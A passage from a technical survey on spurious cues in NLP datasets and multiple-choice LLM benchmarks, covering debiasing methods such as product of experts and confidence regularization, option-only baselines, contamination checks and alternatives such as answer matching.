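The third step is hard to dispute, but the second depends on a very broad idea of what is spurious. "Very good" is positive because of what it means. A model that misclassifies "not very good" needs to learn more about "not", and including longer phrases in the training data would help. Eisenstein's narrower target, features that predict the label without affecting it, avoids the problem because balancing those features never requires balancing the whole text. Schwartz and Stanovsky find a similar definition appealing but subjective, which is fair because someone has to judge which features affect the label.

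The fourth step is weaker for pretrained models, which can learn who the president is from other text. Schwartz and Stanovsky expect pretraining to supply much of this knowledge, so they suggest replacing large training sets with a few examples. Training on balanced data could still teach a model not to use what it knows. They also concede that a dataset can balance out a general fact while keeping versions of it that are tied to a context, such as who was president in 2022, and that partial balancing improves generalization. They favor balancing out social stereotypes, which they don't want models to fall back on.

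Their argument therefore rules out a dataset free of all correlations, but not balancing a dataset for a few chosen cues. They also propose collecting more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer. To illustrate why models should be able to decline, they gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model was 99.99% confident that the review was positive.

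### Training alongside a model that knows only the cue

Changes to training leave the dataset as it is. The best-known method, product of experts, uses a second model that receives only the cue. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) train this cue-only model first and freeze it. They then train the main model with the two models' predictions combined, and use the main model alone at test time. He, Zha and Wang independently proposed the same kind of combination in 2019. They described it as fitting the residual, meaning that the main model learns what the cue-only model leaves unexplained.

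Suppose the frozen model gives label $c$ the probability $b_c$ and the main model gives it $p_c$. The combined probability is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all labels add up to one:

$$\hat p_c=\frac{p_c\,b_c}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}.$$

The reason for multiplying comes from Bayes' rule. Split the input $x$ into the cue $x^{b}$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. Then

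$$P(c\mid x)\;\propto\;P(c\mid x^{-b})\,P(x^{b}\mid c)\;\propto\;P(c\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{P(c\mid x^{b})}{P(c)}.$$

If the labels are equally common, $P(c)$ makes no difference. The frozen model already supplies $P(c\mid x^{b})$, so the product is most accurate when the main model supplies $P(c\mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the cue. For an example with the correct label $y$, the loss is

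$$-\log\hat p_y=-\log p_y-\log b_y+\log\sum_k p_k\,b_k.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second doesn't depend on the main model. The third is new, and it grows when the main model puts its probability on the labels the cue predicts.

For example, if 90% of the hypotheses containing a certain word are labeled contradiction, the frozen model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. We can compare a main model that has learned nothing, and gives each label a probability of one third, with one that has learned the cue and gives the same probabilities as the frozen model. We compute the losses with natural logarithms.

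| Training and main model | Loss when the cue is right | Loss when the cue is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, knows nothing | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary, has learned the cue | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Combined, knows nothing | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Combined, has learned the cue | 0.01 | 5.79 | 0.58 |

Learning the cue lowers the average loss from 1.10 to 0.39 in ordinary training but raises it from 0.39 to 0.58 in combined training, because the product then includes the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident.

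Exceptions, where the cue is wrong, also gain influence. The slope of the loss depends on how much probability the prediction still gives to wrong labels. If the main model gives every label equal probability, this amount is 0.67 on every example in ordinary training. In combined training it is 0.10 where the cue is right and 0.95 where it is wrong, so one exception has about as much effect as nine or ten other examples. The drawback, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model learns little from examples that can be solved with the cue alone, as if the training set were smaller.

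### The learned mixture

The assumption of independence can fail. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial token to the start of MNLI hypotheses. The token matched the label 90% of the time in 80% of the examples, and was random in the rest. A second token, which the frozen cue-only model did not receive, marked whether the first was random. When it was, the main model learned to offset the cue-only model's predictions. It gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of only 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it about a third.

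Their solution, the learned mixture, lets the main model decide how far to trust the cue on each example:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big).$$

The main model learns the function $g(x)$, which is never negative, as it trains. The formula reduces to the ordinary product when $g(x)=1$, and the cue has no effect when $g(x)=0$. In the experiment, $g$ was close to zero when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Accuracy on a test with random tokens was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with the product and 75.8% with the learned mixture. Training without the artificial cue gave 78.9%.

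In the experiments with SQuAD and TriviaQA, however, $g$ averaged close to zero, so the main model could still learn the cue. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the cue's contribution to the prediction to strongly favor some answers over others. They compared these methods with simple reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by $1-b_y$, the probability that the cue-only model gives to wrong labels. In each pair of columns, the first shows results on a test where the cue misleads, and the second shows results on an in-distribution test.

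| Training | HANS | MNLI | AddSent | SQuAD | TriviaQA, places | TriviaQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 | 84.24 | 42.54 | 80.61 | 41.23 | 59.27 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 83.54 | 41.55 | 80.59 | 40.14 | 59.18 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 82.97 | 47.17 | 78.63 | 44.42 | 60.02 |
| Learned mixture | 64.00 | 84.29 | 42.25 | 80.39 | 41.15 | 61.64 |
| Learned mixture with penalty | 66.15 | 83.97 | 51.84 | 75.94 | 47.77 | 57.74 |

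The HANS and MNLI scores are accuracies for BERT. The AddSent and SQuAD scores are F1 for a modified BiDAF, and the TriviaQA scores are exact match for a larger version of that model.

The TriviaQA columns measure reliance on answer types. Clark and colleagues removed all questions whose answer was a place from the training data, then tested the model on questions of that kind. The cue-only model saw only which words of the passage named people, places or other entities. Discounting its predictions raised exact match on place questions from 41.2% to 47.8%. When they held out questions about people instead, the gain was 4.7 points.

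The largest gains come with two caveats. Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on the test sets, because they had no other data in which the cue was misleading. Their best result on AddSent, an F1 of 51.84, also relied on knowing that Jia and Liang's distractors never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. With a cue-only model that ignored this detail, the F1 was 48.30. Wang and Bansal had reached about 77 by training a similar system on varied distractors. Training on more examples therefore works much better when the attack is known, but Clark and colleagues aimed to do without such examples.

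Gains on HANS are also less certain than they appear in the table. Ordinary BERT scored 62.4% here, about 55% in the original HANS study and 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's. Clark and colleagues also found large differences between training runs, so a gain of a few points in one study is weak evidence.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from April 2026, reports 89.1% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training. The share of test items on which the main model agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. The study reweights examples rather than multiplying predictions, despite its title. Each example's weight falls as the hypothesis-only model becomes more confident, whether or not that model is right. An exception to a cue, such as a true hypothesis containing "nobody", therefore gets the same low weight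 as the contradictions that create the cue, whereas Clark and colleagues' reweighting would give it a high one.

The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect main model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, but the study gives two figures for that accuracy, 45.8% and 57.7%. The fall eliminated all the excess agreement if the correct figure is 45.8%, but there was no excess to begin with if it is 57.7%.

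### Making the hypothesis uninformative

A model that has to predict the premise can't ignore it. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from this idea. The probability of a premise $P$, given the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$, satisfies

$$\log P(P\mid H,y)=\log P(y\mid P,H)-\log P(y\mid H)+\log P(P\mid H).$$

They treat the last term as a constant. The remaining terms reward a model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalize it if the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label.

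To estimate the penalty, they attach a second classifier to the part of the network that encodes the hypothesis. This classifier is trained to predict the label, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. This adversarial training reverses the sign of the gradient as it passes from the classifier to the encoder. In a second version, the extra classifier also receives a premise taken from another, randomly chosen example.

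They trained InferSent on SNLI with each version and tested it on twelve other test sets. The first version beat ordinary training on nine of them, mostly by less than two points, and lost an average of 1.1 points on SNLI. The second did so on only five and lost an average of 11.2 points on SNLI, but its gains included 31 points on SICK and 17 on ADD-ONE-RTE.

Those two gains probably do not come from better inference. On SICK, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 56.75%, almost exactly what a model would score by always answering "neutral". The model that gained 17 points on ADD-ONE-RTE got only 34.6% right on SNLI, about what it would score by always giving the same answer.

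On the hard items of SNLI, where relying less on the hypothesis should help most, both versions did worse than ordinary training. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that these items may still contain cues. Another possible reason is that the hypothesis encoder loses useful information along with the artifacts. If the word "sleeping" is a cue, for example, an encoder that removes it also loses part of the sentence's meaning. Their results fit both explanations. A stronger penalty raised the first version's gain on SICK to 11 points, but it also increased the drop on the hard items from 1.8 to 4.2 points.

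### Lowering confidence instead of changing the answer

Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues proposed in 2020, tries to avoid the loss on in-distribution data. It begins with an ordinary trained model, the teacher. A new model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, but with less confidence on examples that the cue predicts. If $t_c$ is the teacher's probability for label $c$, and $b_y$ is again the cue-only model's probability for the correct label, the new target is

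$$s_c=\frac{t_c^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b_y}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.95 and the other two 0.03 and 0.02. If the cue-only model gives the correct label 0.90, the new model's target for that label drops to 0.42, which is still the highest of the three. If the cue-only model gives it only 0.05, the target is 0.94. The new model still learns from every example, but training doesn't reward it for being confident in an answer just because the cue supports it.

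Success is also hard to judge. When Mikula and colleagues applied a method of this kind to SQuAD, scores on other datasets improved, but reliance on the targeted cue hardly fell.

### When nobody has named the cue

Product of experts, the learned mixture and confidence regularization all require a model of the cue, so whoever uses them has to know what the cue is. Adversarial training requires knowing only which part of the input contains the cue. That isn't enough for a cue such as word overlap, which depends on both sentences and can't be detected from either one alone.

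One way around this is to treat a model's mistakes as a sign of which examples contradict its cues. Some methods train a model, find the examples it got wrong, and train again with more weight on those. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested one on MNLI, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 80.1% to 75.4%. They couldn't use it on a collection of online comments because BERT got only about 3% of the training examples wrong. Models also get examples wrong because they are mislabeled or difficult for other reasons, and a model that has memorized the examples that contradict its cues won't get them wrong.

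UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method from August 2026, is meant to identify the cues automatically. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Other steps repair faulty programs and merge duplicates. The method keeps only patterns that predict a label on one part of the data and again on another. It then checks which of these the trained classifier uses, groups the training examples by pattern and label, and passes the groups to existing debiasing techniques.

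The best combination for BERT on MNLI was a product of experts with extra weight on rare pattern-label pairs. It raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS started at 74.5% and rose by 4.1 points. The patterns included word overlap and negation, but this is weak evidence that UNMASK can find unknown cues, because a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the cues in MNLI.

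The online comments are a better test. The task is to detect toxic ones, and ordinary classifiers tend to treat mentions of certain groups of people as a sign of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy on the worst-scoring of 16 groups of comments, defined by label and by which of eight identities a comment mentions. BERT's score rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier study had reached with groups labeled by hand. UNMASK had found six of the eight identities without using those labels, while the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults.

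Retraining only the classifier's last layer on balanced groups worked best on the comments but brought no benefit on MNLI. With a product of experts on the comments, the list of insults gave a better result (69.3%) than UNMASK's patterns (66.0%). Finding the right cues evidently doesn't guarantee that a given technique will use them well.

UNMASK can also find that no correction is needed. In two collections of film reviews, it listed predictive words but found no sign that BERT was using them as shortcuts, and debiasing for them had almost no effect. Its main limitation is that it works only for patterns a short program can detect, such as word overlap, negation and length. It may miss cues that depend on topic or style.

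## Cues in benchmarks that the model was never trained on

Most of the models discussed so far learned their cues from a dataset's own training examples. Developers now usually test a large language model by putting benchmark questions in its prompt, without training it on that benchmark, though some models, such as Flan-T5, were trained on SQuAD. A model that has never trained on a benchmark can't have learned from the benchmark's training set that the longest option is usually right.

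A model can still benefit from patterns in how people made a benchmark it was never trained on. Pretraining text includes many exams and quizzes, from which the model may learn how people tend to write right and wrong answers. Worked examples in the prompt can also reveal patterns specific to the benchmark. The benchmark itself may also have been in the pretraining text, so that the model has memorized some of the answers. Unlike a cue, a memorized answer doesn't help with new questions by the same writers.

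### Choosing an answer without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. This resembles the hypothesis-only baseline for NLI, except that the models were prompted instead of trained on the task. They used three benchmarks with four options per question: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text).

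In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. Llama 2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, which was 33 percentage points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal which answer is right.

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. To check for memorization, they kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them. Only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well, and only one result was above the baseline, by very little. However, a model that had memorized an answer's wording but not its letter could fail this check and still pick the right option in the main experiment.

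In a test for cues within single options, the models saw one option at a time and had to say whether it was correct. A model that accepted $k$ options, including the right one, scored $1/k$, as if it then guessed among them. It scored zero if it accepted only wrong options, and $1/4$ if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together, which suggests that with all four they were also comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better with one option at a time.

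The third explanation was that models infer the original question from the options. When models were asked to write a question that fits the options and then answer it, they did about as well on ARC and MMLU as with the options alone. In a manual check of Llama 2's output on ARC, 43 of the invented questions were answerable and led to the right option. Of these, 42% had the same meaning as the original question. None of the invented questions that led to a wrong option did. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the successes but not all.

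### No worked examples, and more reasoning

The 2024 prompts included between 5 and 25 worked examples, each with its options and the correct letter, so the models could have picked up cues from them. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models without examples on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All 12 still scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, so worked examples may help but aren't necessary for beating chance.

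Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy in most of the 36 combinations when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Longer reasoning added little to accuracy.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they chose. Balepur and colleagues classified 180 of these texts from three models on ARC. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as when one chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. These cues were associated with wrong choices. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for what the options had in common or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one.

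Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. These reasoning texts passed several checks, such as whether another model could tell from the reasoning which option the first model had chosen, but Balepur and colleagues treat them only as "soft evidence".

### A judges' exam filtered against one model

Deleting the questions that one model can answer from the options alone can leave many that another model can answer the same way. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this filter on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

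Some models score above chance just because they favor a letter that happens to be right more often. If a model picks position $j$ with frequency $q_j$, whatever the options say, and the right answer is there with frequency $g_j$, its expected accuracy is $\sum_j q_j g_j$. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29.0% of the questions. Its expected accuracy was therefore

$$0.92\cdot 0.290+0.00\cdot 0.245+0.07\cdot 0.241+0.01\cdot 0.223\approx 0.29,$$

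almost exactly what it scored. The table shows how far each model exceeded the score that its position habit would give.

| Model | Accuracy from options alone | Points above position habit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 0.5 |

Filtering a benchmark against one model therefore does not stop a stronger model from exploiting its cues. Schwartz and Stanovsky noted that larger models soon did well on datasets built with such filters, but those models may have been better at the task. That explanation does not apply to GPT-5.6's result here, because it did not see the question.

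The format of the options also matters. On another legal benchmark, LEXam, the same test found no advantage over chance. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. The options in the Ukrainian exam are complete legal claims. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognize "minor" as the code's wording. Even someone who doesn't might suspect that the writer made one of these options by altering the other, and that one of them is right.

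### Separating memory from inference

The Ukrainian questions and answers have been public since July 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. To test for this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Examiners make up the wrong options, so knowing the law doesn't help a model reproduce them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure. But when given only the options, neither model did better on the questions whose wrong options it could reproduce.

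This is evidence against memory as the main explanation, but it is not conclusive. The confidence intervals are wide, and for Gemini they include an advantage of up to 14 points on the questions it seemed to remember. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the exam's publication, showed almost no advantage from the options, but it is a weaker model. A better comparison would need a model as strong as GPT-5.6 trained only on older text.

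Other benchmarks may be more likely to have appeared in training data. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used a language model and web searches to look for questions from 12 benchmarks online. They found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Across benchmarks, models tended to score higher on the questions that were online. However, being online is only an indirect sign that a question was in a model's training data, and the automatic check agreed with human checkers in 71% of cases.

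### What training on the options can find

When a model is prompted with only the answer options, its score depends on both the benchmark and the model. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how much a benchmark's options reveal about the correct answers by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

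| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23% when it was prompted with the options without being trained. Training evidently taught it cues that it did not use otherwise, so the higher score after training shows that the benchmark contains cues, not how the prompted model answers.

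GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, shows why both measurements are useful. When prompted without the question, models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model identified the correct answers even more easily on GoldenSwag.

MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four answer options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. The trained model's margin over chance rose from 14 points on MMLU to 31 on MMLU-Pro, even though more options make guessing harder. The hypotheses GPT-4 wrote for NLI had revealed their labels in the same way.

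### Surface features of true and false answers

A trained language model can reveal that cues exist without identifying them. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for simple cues in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which pairs a true and a false answer for each of 790 questions. TruthfulQA's creators had introduced this version because models could often answer the original by picking the odd one out.

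A logistic regression classified 68.9% of the answers correctly as true or false without using the questions. Its inputs were six features of each answer: whether it starts with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it uses hedging words such as "probably", its number of words, their average length, and how varied the words are. The classifier ranked a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one 71.5% of the time (the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing.

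Negation was the strongest cue. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 59.2%. But the cue comes partly from the subject matter, because when a question asks what happens if someone breaks a superstition, the true answer may well be "nothing".

The same six features also revealed cues in other benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, a test for detecting made-up answers, the AUC was 97.3%, mainly because the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the AUC was only 50.9%.

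To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most strengthened the cues. They scored each pair $i$ by

$$b_i=\sum_{f=1}^{6}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\,\mathbf 1\{\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar\Delta_f>0\}.$$

Here $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference in feature $f$ between the pair's true and false answers, $\bar\Delta_f$ is the average difference in the dataset, and $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for the feature. The last factor is 1 if the pair follows the general tendency and 0 if it doesn't. After each removal they retrained the classifier. Once the AUC was no higher than 53%, they put back any pairs that did not push it above that limit.

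This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier was 52.2% accurate. The pruning kept 78 of 100 pairs about general misconceptions but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, so the cleaned test also covers somewhat different material.

Namjoo and colleagues report how pruning changed the ranking of 14 open models, not how far their scores fell. The rankings before and after pruning had a correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. About 8% of the random subsets changed the ranking more than pruning did. This small difference does not show whether the models used the cues, because the ranking would also stay the same if the cues helped every model equally.

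In a second experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either all the TruthfulQA pairs or only the cleaned ones. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers contained the negations and hedges. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 26.7% after training on all pairs and 45.0% after training on the cleaned ones. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine models. On new pairs written without regard to the cues, cleaning made no significant difference for any model. Training on TruthfulQA can therefore make a classifier rely on negation, but this experiment doesn't show that a model merely prompted with its questions does so.

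### Is inferring the question a shortcut?

Balepur and colleagues give an example in which the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, a model could reach the right answer, the can, in two ways that give the same accuracy. It could choose the can because it is the only option related to drinks, or it could notice that the others are hard to recycle and infer that the question is about recycling.

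The second method is arguably a real ability because it requires knowledge of the subject, often the same knowledge the question is meant to test. Students who know part of the material make similar guesses. On this view, a high score from options alone does not invalidate a benchmark. *BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and guess the question incorrectly. One weakness of this rule is that a model that remembers the benchmark would also guess the question correctly.

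The case against is that the ability depends on seeing the right answer along with three wrong ones, which people who ask a model for help don't usually supply. Inferring the usual question also doesn't show that a model can deal with an unusual one. If the question were which of the four objects belongs in a car engine, the answer would be motor oil, but a model that relied on guessing the question from the options would still choose the can.

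Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims about the score. On a benchmark of legal or scientific knowledge, success through inference is still partly evidence of that knowledge, but it is not evidence that the model understands and answers the question it was given.

Even then, some of the score remains meaningful. On 400 of the Ukrainian questions, GPT-5.6 was right 95.7% of the time with the question and 52.4% without it. It therefore got at least 43.3% of the questions ($95.7-52.4$) right only when it could see them. The question may contribute much more than that, since a model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has it. A more direct test would keep the options and rewrite the question so that another option becomes correct, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with NLI premises.

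### Removing the options or adding more

Chandak and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with answer matching, in which the model doesn't see the options. It answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. On mathematics problems, even a small matching model agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the free answers, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Multiple-choice results on the same scale agreed with that check much less, at 0.26.

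When Chandak and colleagues applied the method to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model they tested scored 60%. The ranking of models also changed. More than half of the questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro were unusable because they had no unique answer without the options. They also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague or multiple answers.

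Such a drop reflects more than shortcuts. Recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, and the options also show how precise an answer should be. *MRI-Eval* (2026) reports accuracies of 88% to 95% with options and 14% to 30% without them on questions about operating GE's magnetic resonance scanners. The models may have found the right option by using a cue, by elimination, or by recognizing a fact they couldn't recall unaided.

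In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) keep the options but make elimination harder. They combine several questions about the same passage or topic, put all their options into one list, and ask the model to match each question with its answer, so an option that is wrong for one question may be right for another. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning where it could be turned off.

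| Benchmark | Gemini 3.8 Flash, separate options | Gemini 3.8 Flash, combined list | Qwen2.5-7B, separate options | Qwen2.5-7B, combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long passages) | 95.5% | 92.3% | 70.4% | 46.7% |
| RACE (school reading tests) | 96.3% | 92.9% | 89.5% | 63.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 25.0% |
| GPQA | 88.7% | 81.2% | 31.6% | 23.4% |

On RACE, the two models are less than 7 points apart in the ordinary format but 29 points apart with the combined list. The length of the list does not itself cause the losses. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers from unrelated passages, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as in the ordinary format. Some of the lost accuracy had come from legitimate elimination, such as ruling out an option because the passage contradicts it.

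Gemini's small losses are compatible with Ovcharov's finding that the strongest models get the most from options alone, because the two experiments measure different things. A strong model that sees only the options can use its knowledge to guess what was asked, but when it also sees the question, it can often find the answer directly and has less need to eliminate options.

Multiple choice also guarantees that one of the options is right, much as SQuAD 1.1 guaranteed that the passage contained the answer. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five right answers from each combined QuALITY list and let the models reply that there was no answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an option for 17% of the questions whose answer was missing, and seven of the eight open models did so for 87% to 100%. When the researchers asked the questions separately and listed "none of these" as an option, every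 model made this mistake less often.
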